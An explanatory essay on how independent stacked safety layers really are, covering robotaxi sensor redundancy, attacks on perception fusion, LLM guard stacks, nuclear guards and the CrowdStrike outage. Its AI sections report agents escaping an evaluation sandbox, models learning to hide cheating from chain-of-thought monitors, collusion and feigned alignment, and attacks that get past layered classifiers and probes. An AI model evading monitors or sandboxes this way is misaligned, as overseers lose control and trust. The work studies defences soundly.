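Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, adds a separate collision checker to its main driving system. According to the company's safety framework, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the checker uses its own perception and algorithms to judge whether the main system's planned path is safe. Zoox's job advertisement *Director Collision Avoidance System* lists lidar, radar, cameras and infrared as the checker's inputs. If the checker and the main system use the same physical sensors, a false signal will reach both, even if their software is different.

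Waymo belongs in two of these groups because it fuses its sensors and has also described an independent collision-avoidance system. General Motors has described one too. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) found that the two companies' safety reports gave little detail on how their cars resolve disagreements between duplicated channels.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 also mixes the approaches. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the main channel fuses all the sensors, while separate checks each use one sensor channel. The car switches to a safe fallback path if at least two checks find a violation. One sensor therefore cannot trigger the fallback alone, whether it is faulty or has correctly detected an obstacle the others missed.

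| Arrangement | What is separate | What can still defeat the whole arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Fused perception | The sensors | A mistake in the fusion step or the planner |
| Separate perception systems (Mobileye) | The sensors and the models of the surroundings | A wrong map, a wrong driving rule, or an object that both systems miss |
| Separate collision checker (Zoox) | The perception software and algorithms | False data from any shared sensor, or an object that both systems miss |

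### Why Mobileye expects to need less test driving

Mobileye argues for separation partly because testing would otherwise require too much driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of deaths in human driving at one per million hours and argued that society would expect a self-driving car to be a thousand times safer. Showing a rate of one death per billion hours by driving alone would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. A car with ten times that death rate would still have a 37% chance of completing 100 million hours without a death. The test would also have to start again after every change to the software.

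They proposed three perception subsystems that vote on whether an action is safe. A subsystem can make two kinds of dangerous mistake: a *miss*, in which it approves an unsafe action, usually because it has not detected an object, and a *ghost*, in which it wrongly rejects every action and calls for emergency braking. The calculation has four steps:

1. Let p be the highest probability, per hour, that any one subsystem makes a given kind of mistake.
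2. The vote produces a miss only if at least two subsystems miss together, and three subsystems form three pairs.
3. Suppose that any pair misses together at most c times as often as it would if the two were independent. The probability for each pair is then at most cp², and for all three pairs 3cp².
4. The same limit applies to ghosts, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6cp².

If the subsystems are fully independent, c is 1. A total rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour then requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake in 77,000 hours. Developers would need to test each subsystem for roughly 100,000 hours instead of a billion, and they could use recorded driving.

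The required time between a subsystem's mistakes grows with the square root of c, which is how many times as often pairs fail together as independence predicts. Each subsystem can make at most one mistake in 770,000 hours if c is 100, and one in 7.7 million hours if c is 10,000.

Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, gave a simpler version of the argument in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020). If a camera system and a radar-lidar system each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by his own figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours of human driving, it is 2,000 times safer.

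His goal was 10 million hours between failures of the whole system. By the correlation formula given earlier, a correlation of just 0.01 would reduce the 100 million hours to about one million. To meet the goal, no more than one in 1,000 of the camera system's failures may coincide with a failure of the other system. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 camera failures without a coincidence. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that is 30 million hours of driving, the same amount needed to test the complete car directly. Testing the systems separately therefore saves driving time only if developers assume independence rather than prove it by driving.

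Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defended the assumption by comparing how the sensors fail. Bad weather affects cameras much more than radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera may miss an object in fog, while lidar may report a ghost because its laser reflects off the droplets. Since the calculation counts misses and ghosts separately, they expected the failures to be close to independent.

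This is a good reason to expect low correlation in bad weather, but it doesn't show how low. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) tested neural networks on simple image-classification problems and found correlated errors, even when the networks were trained to fail independently or given data from different simulated sensors. These problems were much simpler than driving, so the size of the correlation may be different in cars.

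In August 2026, Mobileye's *True Redundancy* page still claimed that its approach needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for fused sensors. But the company no longer treats a low failure rate as enough. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls for a failure rate at least as good as that of human drivers and the removal of "unreasonable risk".

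Zoox adds up the predicted risks from each part of its system and compares the predictions with what its robotaxis do on the road. A Zoox representative said in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that 3 million miles had given the company high confidence in its predictions. At 30 miles an hour, that distance takes 100,000 hours. Human drivers would cause about two injury crashes and 0.1 deaths in that time, based on the rates above. The mileage can therefore reveal a serious error in the predicted rate of minor crashes, but it provides little evidence about deaths.

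Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but it does not define "significantly" or publish its fleet's current result (The Next Web, 2026). The framework is Zoox's own method, not an independent certification (Axios).

### An object that both cameras and lidar miss

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares his design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same time. The comparison is fair for software faults, but an attacker can ruin both phones at once by pouring water into the pocket that holds them.

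Cao and colleagues looked for something similar in fused perception. Earlier attacks mostly worked on one type of sensor. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects lidar, and the lasers used against lidar had not been shown to fool camera networks. Combining the two methods would require precise timing and more equipment. An object's shape affects both sensors because it determines where lidar's laser points land and how the object looks in an image. The researchers made small changes to the shapes of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone that looked slightly worn, so that the car's networks would fail to detect them.

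They attacked the fusion software in two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. Most of the tests were digital or on a small scale:

| Test | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes | Digital changes to real recordings | Over 91% of attacks succeeded |
| 3D-printed object and a vehicle carrying lidar | Physical, lidar only | Lidar software missed it in 107 of 108 frames |
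| 3D-printed object, camera and lidar | Physical, miniature scale | Both missed it at 85–90% of 20 positions |
| Altered traffic cone and the complete Apollo system | Simulator | Collision in all 100 runs, compared with none for a normal cone |

The results show that one object can defeat both sensors, but not how often the attack would work against a robotaxi in traffic. The researchers did not drive a full-size car equipped with both sensors toward a printed object. They also assumed that the attacker knew the fusion software completely. Objects designed against one fusion program worked against another about 75% of the time, so keeping the software secret would give only limited protection.

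Keeping the camera and lidar systems separate removes the fusion step, but it does not help if both networks miss the object. The earlier argument about fog doesn't apply, because both sensors make the same kind of mistake. In a vote among a camera, a lidar and a radar, the camera and lidar would outvote a radar that had detected the obstacle. Cao and colleagues did not attack radar. They thought an emergency brake based on radar or ultrasound might still react, but warned that such brakes are imperfect and that a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind.

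Adding a different kind of algorithm may protect a vehicle better than adding another sensor with another neural network. The altered cone still reflects laser light, so the geometric detector in Perception Simplex might find it even though the network misses it. An attacker would then need an object that evades both the network and the geometric detector.

Separate sensors make other attacks harder. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, draws on research that used invisible light against vehicles, lasers to remove objects from lidar data, and dirt patterns on the road to mislead lane-keeping software. If a car can brake safely on the evidence of either perception system, an attacker who can blind only the cameras cannot hide an obstacle from the car. The survey's title calls attacks on sensor fusion an "emerging threat", although the examples from Cao and colleagues are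 five years old.

### How a false satellite signal can take over a fused position

A car also fuses sensor data to find its own position, usually by combining satellite signals, motion sensors and lidar readings matched to a map. A false satellite signal should have little effect, because the other sources contradict it. *Drift with Devil* (Shen et al., 2020) found that the fusion step itself can cause this protection to fail.

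Fusion software gives more weight to sources that currently seem reliable. When the lidar match becomes uncertain, the software relies more on the satellite position, and a false one can pull the combined estimate away from the true position. The lidar position is still roughly correct, but the software may reject it as an error because it now differs from the estimate. That leaves little to counteract the false signal. Researchers have called this a take-over effect.

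In tests on six sets of sensor data recorded on real drives, the attack succeeded in at least 97% of attempts to move a car off the road and at least 91.3% of attempts to move it into oncoming traffic. These results were computed, and no transmitter was used to deceive a moving car. They still show that adding a correct sensor gives no lasting protection if the software can start to ignore it.

A monitor could avoid the take-over by comparing each source with the lane boundaries separately, as on the delivery drone, but if two sources conflicted, the comparison would not show which one to trust. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a supervisor that switches to a safe-stop planner when positioning fails. Such a supervisor would help against a false signal only if it detected the disagreement before the fusion software discarded the correct source.

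### The Tempe crash

A fused system can also lose track of a person without an attack, and a separate collision-avoidance system can help only if it is switched on. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo XC90, with cameras, radar and lidar feeding one perception process. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

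| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". |
| 1.5 | The software finds an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision but suppresses braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually. |
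| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, with the car travelling at 39 miles an hour. |

The car reported no sensor failure. But each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. More sensors would not necessarily have helped, because the same software would have processed their detections.

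The Volvo also had its own factory safety system, which could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake automatically, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

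Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed track with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

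Uber's software did not replace what the company had switched off. It limited its own braking to about 0.7 g, although the car could reach about 0.9 g, and would not brake hard only to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for objects that were not there, and relied on the human operator to take over during that second.

The operator watched the road for only about one of the last six seconds, while her phone streamed a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which removed another person who might have noticed the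 danger.

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. In April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco braked unnecessarily hard after its software wrongly predicted a collision, and a motorcycle ran into the back of it, according to a recall document from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The document attributes the error to Zoox's automated driving software in general, not specifically to the separate collision checker.

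Uber had resolved the technical conflict in the Volvo by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018. It had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority in different situations, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on while Uber's system drove. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, compared with 45 before the crash.

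## How independent are the layers that guard AI models?

Developers of AI models also stack several imperfect defences instead of relying on one. Most of the layers around a language model are language models themselves, or depend on what the guarded model writes, so they may miss the same things. A car's radar and camera, by contrast, work on different physical principles.

### A typical stack

A company that offers a language model usually combines several of these layers:

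| Layer | How it works | What it can share with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. | The whole network |
| Input and output classifiers | A second model labels the request, the answer or both as harmful or harmless. | Training data, and sometimes a parent model |
| Probes | A simple formula turns the model's internal activity into a harmfulness score. | The internal activity |
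| Rules on tool use | Conventional software blocks actions that match a forbidden pattern, such as deleting a database. | The text of the action, which the model writes |
| Human review | A person decides the cases that other layers pass on. | The model's account of what it did |

Companies also check models before release and monitor them in use. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists safety training, behavioural testing, code review by AI agents and monitoring of the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes while working on a task.

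Buying the classifier from another company removes only some of the links between the layers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that models from different vendors usually learn from overlapping public data, and that the models in two roles may also share a parent model, a training procedure or the software that feeds them text. Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they read the automated verdict before forming their own.

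All the layers also depend on the model acting only through the routes they guard. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

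### Errors that language models share

Two language models can make the same mistake even if different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models from different vendors were both wrong, they usually gave the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models agree on mistakes beyond what chance would produce. It found that errors were becoming more alike as models became more capable, and that models that shared more errors were worse at overseeing each other.

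This trend makes better models less useful as monitors than a developer might hope. A newer monitor may miss fewer cases overall, but a larger share of its misses may be cases that the guarded model also gets wrong.

Ghanem proposes a direct test of whether a program that writes code and another that checks it fail independently. The test divides the rate at which the checker misses the first program's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If the checker misses 20% of the first program's flaws and 5% of the others, the ratio is 4, and multiplying the two programs' separate error rates would understate the escaped flaws by a factor of four. Ghanem has not measured this ratio across programs that write, defend and attack software, and presents the claim that they fail together as a hypothesis.

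### Rules and model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measures shared errors among five layers that check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. The data contain 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 are dangerous enough to block. One layer is a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus.

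Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. That is a correlation of about 0.43, close to the 0.4 in the earlier worked example. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, yet the rules and Opus both missed only 1.3%, compared with the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang expresses such results as a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*: how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would produce the joint miss rate observed. If J is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, the number is

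n = ln J ⁄ ln g.

For Haiku and Opus, J is 5.2%, g is 10.5% and n is about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, n is about 2.1. When layers have unequal miss rates, n is above 1 even if their errors overlap completely. For example, if one layer misses 1% of cases and another misses 10%, including all of the first layer's misses, n is 1.33. Yang therefore reports the minimum n, the value under complete overlap, beside each result.

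The results also depend on what happens when a layer asks for human review. Yang counted such requests first as catches and then as misses:

| Stack | Dangerous actions missed by all layers, of 560 (review counts as a catch) | The same (review counts as a miss) | Equivalent layers (review counts as a miss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 53 | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 | 1.32 |
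| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 31 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7 | 2.09 |

GPT-5.5 flagged 47 dangerous actions for human review. With a person available to review them, its miss rate was 1.4%, the lowest of any judge; without one, it was 9.8%. Without human reviewers, the rules combined with any single judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together.

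Adding a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, did not help much. Pairing it with another judge was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself, but caught a few that the judges had missed.

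These results favour combining different kinds of mechanism, but they do not show that rules and judges are independent. Yang set a limit in advance on how strong any remaining association could be, but the data were too sparse to rule out a stronger one. The rule layer and the test cases also come from Yang's own project. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two sets of cases that the project had used to tune or repair them, but 52.9% in a third set about cloud services and software pipelines.

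Every layer missed most cases in a set of risky code from another team. On that set, the rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

No adversary adapted to the layers in any of these tests. Yang points out that someone who knew the forbidden patterns could word an action to avoid them all, and the stack would then work no better than the judge alone.

### Three meanings of "fail together"

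Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use an adversary that knew the defences. They found that "these two safeguards fail together" can mean three different things:

- **The same requests are vulnerable.** An attacker targets each safeguard separately, and the same harmful requests succeed against both, perhaps with different wording.
- **The same input gets through.** Both safeguards receive identical text and both let it pass. The correlation formula given earlier applies to this case.
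- **The assembled stack fails.** The attacker targets all the safeguards at once, as an attacker on a real service would.

A pair of safeguards can do badly on the first measure and well on the second. If one wording of a request gets past a filter and another gets past a classifier, the request can get past either safeguard alone, but each might block the wording that defeated the other.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests to test seven safeguards on Vicuna and Llama 2, two small open models from 2023. The safeguards were two filters for unusual text, a separate guard model, two probes, an instruction reminding the model to refuse, and a vote over altered copies of the request.

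On the first measure, the experiment could not distinguish the failures shared by any pair of safeguards from the repeatability of the attack. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, correlations on Vicuna ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two separate runs of the same attack on Vicuna with *no* safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, because the same requests tended to succeed each time. No pair exceeded that baseline by more than 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094.

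Much of the association came from differences in how hard it was to make the model answer each request. Adjusting for these differences removed 71% of the average correlation between those pairs on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in separately written programs.

On the second measure, some safeguards appeared to fail together because they blocked almost no attacks. One filter and one probe blocked none of 800 attack prompts, and two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30. The first pair had a perfect correlation of 1.0, the same as two safeguards that were switched off. A designer could easily mistake such a correlation for a shared blind spot, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the undefended model in the comparison.

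Six safeguards, excluding the guard model, all failed on the same 47% of requests when the attacker targeted them one at a time. When the attacker targeted the assembled stack, 57.3% of attacks succeeded, more than the separate tests suggested. The strongest of the six let through 64.7% by itself, so adding the other five reduced successful attacks by only about seven percentage points. None of the four pairs that the researchers attacked as a unit did better than its stronger member alone.

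The guard model provided most of the protection, but only against one kind of attack. It reduced that attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second kind, which used about a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard and 22% of the time with no safeguard.

Larger models and commercial safeguards may behave differently. The method is also uninformative when a safeguard nearly always works, because there are too few failures to compare. On Llama 2, only about 15% of attacks succeeded without a safeguard, so the baseline was too unstable to draw a conclusion about any pair.

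Yang cites an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's work as finding correlations similar to those between Yang's judges. In the revised version, Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that they had described safeguards as failing on the same inputs when the inputs were different. Yang's judges all read the same actions, so the two sets of correlations measure different things, which weakens the comparison.

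### A probe combined with a separate classifier

Anthropic has tried to make its layers complement each other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its previous system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers got past both by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, or by having the model answer in language that made sense only when read with the request.

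The two classifiers used separate evidence, but neither had enough. Anthropic replaced them with one that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, or about half as many per query. If the two systems were equally strong, a difference at least this favourable to the new one would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time, because testers found so few weaknesses.

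The current design adds a probe and works in two stages:

1. The guarded model produces internal activity as it writes. The probe multiplies those values by learned weights and adds them up, which costs almost nothing because the model has already computed them.
2. If the probe's score is low, the exchange continues.
3. If it is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines its score with the probe's to decide whether to block.

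On a fixed set of known attacks, the probe and the classifier together did better than either alone, which suggests that they respond to partly different signs of harm. But they are not fully separate. The probe depends on the guarded model's activity, and in the earlier versions that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Anthropic built the classifiers from its Claude Haiku models to guard Claude Opus 4.

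An attack succeeds if either stage misses it, so the two stages are also not two layers in the sense used so far. If the probe misses an attack, the classifier never examines it. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives. The system then misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7%. If both examined everything, either could block, and their errors were independent, it would miss 0.1%. Designers can reduce first-stage misses by making that stage over-sensitive, since a false alarm there only triggers a second check. In an earlier two-stage version without probes, the first stage sent about 10% of all traffic to the second.

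This arrangement is meant to save computing power while keeping the protection strong. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing power as the single classifier and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found one method that made the system answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

This is stronger evidence than a test on fixed examples, but Anthropic both built the system and ran the trial. Nobody in the paid test programme had found such a method against the earlier two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later found one.

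Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show why the probe needs other defences alongside it. Their better probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests to Vicuna but none of 300 attacks adapted to the probe. Their adversary could check its attempts against the probe directly, whereas Anthropic's testers sent queries to a complete system. Someone with a copy of the guarded model and its probe would be in a stronger position than those testers.

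### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

The innermost layer, the model's own trained behaviour, may also combine several techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail:

- High cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for example by accepting a less capable system.
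- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves too suddenly for the technique to keep up.
- Early deception: a system learns to feign good behaviour early in its training.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
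- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Unsafe generalisation: good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Their table gives these results:

| Technique | Exposed to | Unclear | Avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate a model's answers | 5 | 0 | High cost, collusion |
| AI feedback: another model rates them against written principles | 6 | 0 | High cost |
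| Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 | High cost |
| Debate: two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 | Early deception |
| Representation engineering: developers alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 | All but early deception and unsafe generalisation |
| Scientist AI: a system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 | Early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, unsafe generalisation |
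| Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results | 2 | 0 | All but high cost and unsafe generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three techniques that fit most easily into current training. They share five failure modes, so using all three adds less protection than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, unsafe generalisation, which makes them a promising pair in theory. But nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model, or that the two are compatible.

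Dung and Mai base these entries on argument rather than experiments, and call the analysis "highly exploratory". An entry shows that a technique could fail under a condition, but not how likely the failure is or whether two techniques would fail at the same time. Some entries are also debatable. For example, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The analysis is therefore better suited to choosing which combinations to test than to estimating a joint failure rate.

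### Training a model against its monitor

Training can weaken a monitor that was independent when its designers built it. Suppose a developer monitors a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating and lowers the model's reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing anything that sets off the monitor, and it earns the same reward in both cases.

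The alarm count does not show which of the two has happened. In this invented example, the monitor raises no false alarms:

| Situation, in 10,000 tasks | Tasks with cheating | Alarms | Monitor's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| After training, if the model mostly stopped cheating | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| After training, if it learned to hide cheating | 50 | 5 | 90% |

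To tell the last two rows apart, the developer needs evidence that was not used in the reward, such as a manual check of the finished work. If that check later becomes part of the reward, the model may learn to evade it too.

The delivery drone has the same problem if its planner loses points whenever the geofence forces a landing. The planner may learn to stay away from the boundary, but it may also learn to prefer streets where reflected signals make the drone appear further inside the permitted area than it is. In a simulator, the operator knows the drone's true position and can deduct points for leaving the area whether or not the geofence detects it, so the planner gains nothing from exploiting geofence errors.

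OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score its models during training. This removes the direct reward for misleading reasoning while leaving the reasoning available to monitors. The separation works only if every training run removes the chain of thought before the grader receives the transcript.

OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally saw the chain of thought during some training of recent models. It presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer works outside OpenAI but discussed the review with its staff.

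The condition of this monitor matters more as OpenAI relies on it more widely. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was expanding chain-of-thought monitoring, which had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI also finds it reassuring that its reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, because this makes it harder for them to hide something there. That protection could disappear if later models become better at controlling what they write.

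## When do extra layers and separation make matters worse?

Hiding a model's chain of thought from its graders is an easy form of separation, because it only requires removing some text. Most other forms take more work, because each added layer needs its own updates, staff and connections. Any of these can fail or give an attacker a way in, so a new defence can cause harm that would not have occurred without it.

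### Sagan's argument about nuclear guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure. He described three ways this could happen, which apply to machines as well as guards.

One is that an added component can start a common-cause failure. Sagan's example is aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine stops independently with probability p, and each has a probability f of a destructive fire. With n engines, the probability of losing the aircraft is about

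pⁿ + nf.

If p is 10⁻³ and f is 10⁻⁷, the result is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for two engines, 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ for three and 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ for four, so the aircraft is less safe with four engines than with three.

At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the engine fire is a guard who works for the attackers. If one guard in 100 would help attackers, the chance of having at least one such guard is 5% among five guards and 18% among 20. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

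People may also check less carefully when they know that others are checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two pilots who were supposed to confirm independently what kind of helicopters they had seen. The second pilot could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

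The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman describes operators who run a machine past its first limit because they expect a second detector to catch any problem, which leaves the second detector as the only one in use.

### When more guards still help

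How much these effects matter depends on their size, which nobody has measured well. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how sensitive Sagan's shirking example is to one assumption. Sagan gave a single guard a 75% chance of stopping an attack and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's chance for each guard added. Bunn multiplied each guard's chance by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. The chance that at least one guard succeeds is then:

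| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the multiplied versions more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think six guards are useless. He suggests settling the question with mock attacks, which US nuclear sites already hold, although guards may shirk less when they know they are being tested.

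A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) partly supports Sagan. In it, insiders could make security fall as managers hired more guards. Neither shirking nor overcompensation reduced security by itself. Shirking wasted effort, and it made the insider problem worse because managers hired still more guards to compensate. The simulation used invented values for all these effects, so it shows that Sagan's account is coherent, not that it is true. In an earlier version, Ghaffarzadegan also found that security recovered if managers increased their capacity to supervise guards as they hired more.

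Extra guards can also make an insider less dangerous. Bunn points out that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among 20 is not. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone where one person could cause a catastrophe. Having more guards can improve morale too. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of defeating.

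Redundancy therefore still helps if one bad component cannot defeat the others, if supervision keeps up with the number of components, and if each checker has to do the whole check. For example, the delivery drone's operator could apply the two-person rule to geofence changes. Two engineers would have to approve each change, and each would test it before seeing the other's verdict.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

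CrowdStrike sells software that detects and blocks attacks on computers. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe all programs and stop a malicious one before it does harm. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update disabled millions of computers and caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the sequence:

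1. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of detection rule. The file defining it listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20.
2. The test rules, and the first rules that customers received, accepted any value for the 21st input. The program therefore never had to read it, and the mismatch went unnoticed.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value for the 21st input.
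4. An automatic validator passed the rule, because it compared the rule with the definition and the definition listed 21 inputs.
5. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and caused a memory error. An error of this kind in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

The software also starts early, so that malware cannot start before it. This left many of the affected machines unable to restart.

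The validator failed because it relied on the same wrong definition as the rule it was checking. Running the rule in the real program would have exposed the mismatch, and CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release. The program also now checks the length of its list before reading from it. New rules go to a small group of computers first and then to the others in stages, and customers can choose when to receive them.

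Microsoft has tried to limit the damage a security product can do. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), it promised selected security companies a private preview in July 2025 of a Windows version that lets their products run outside the kernel, like ordinary applications. If a product crashed there, the computer would normally keep running. Microsoft also announced a tool that lets administrators remotely repair computers, even ones that cannot start.

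It is unclear how far the move out of the kernel had progressed by autumn 2026. Geller describes a joint effort to redesign Windows and the security products, not a completed switch. A product outside the kernel may also be able to monitor less activity and have fewer ways to block an attack. CrowdStrike wrote in 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver entirely.

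### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

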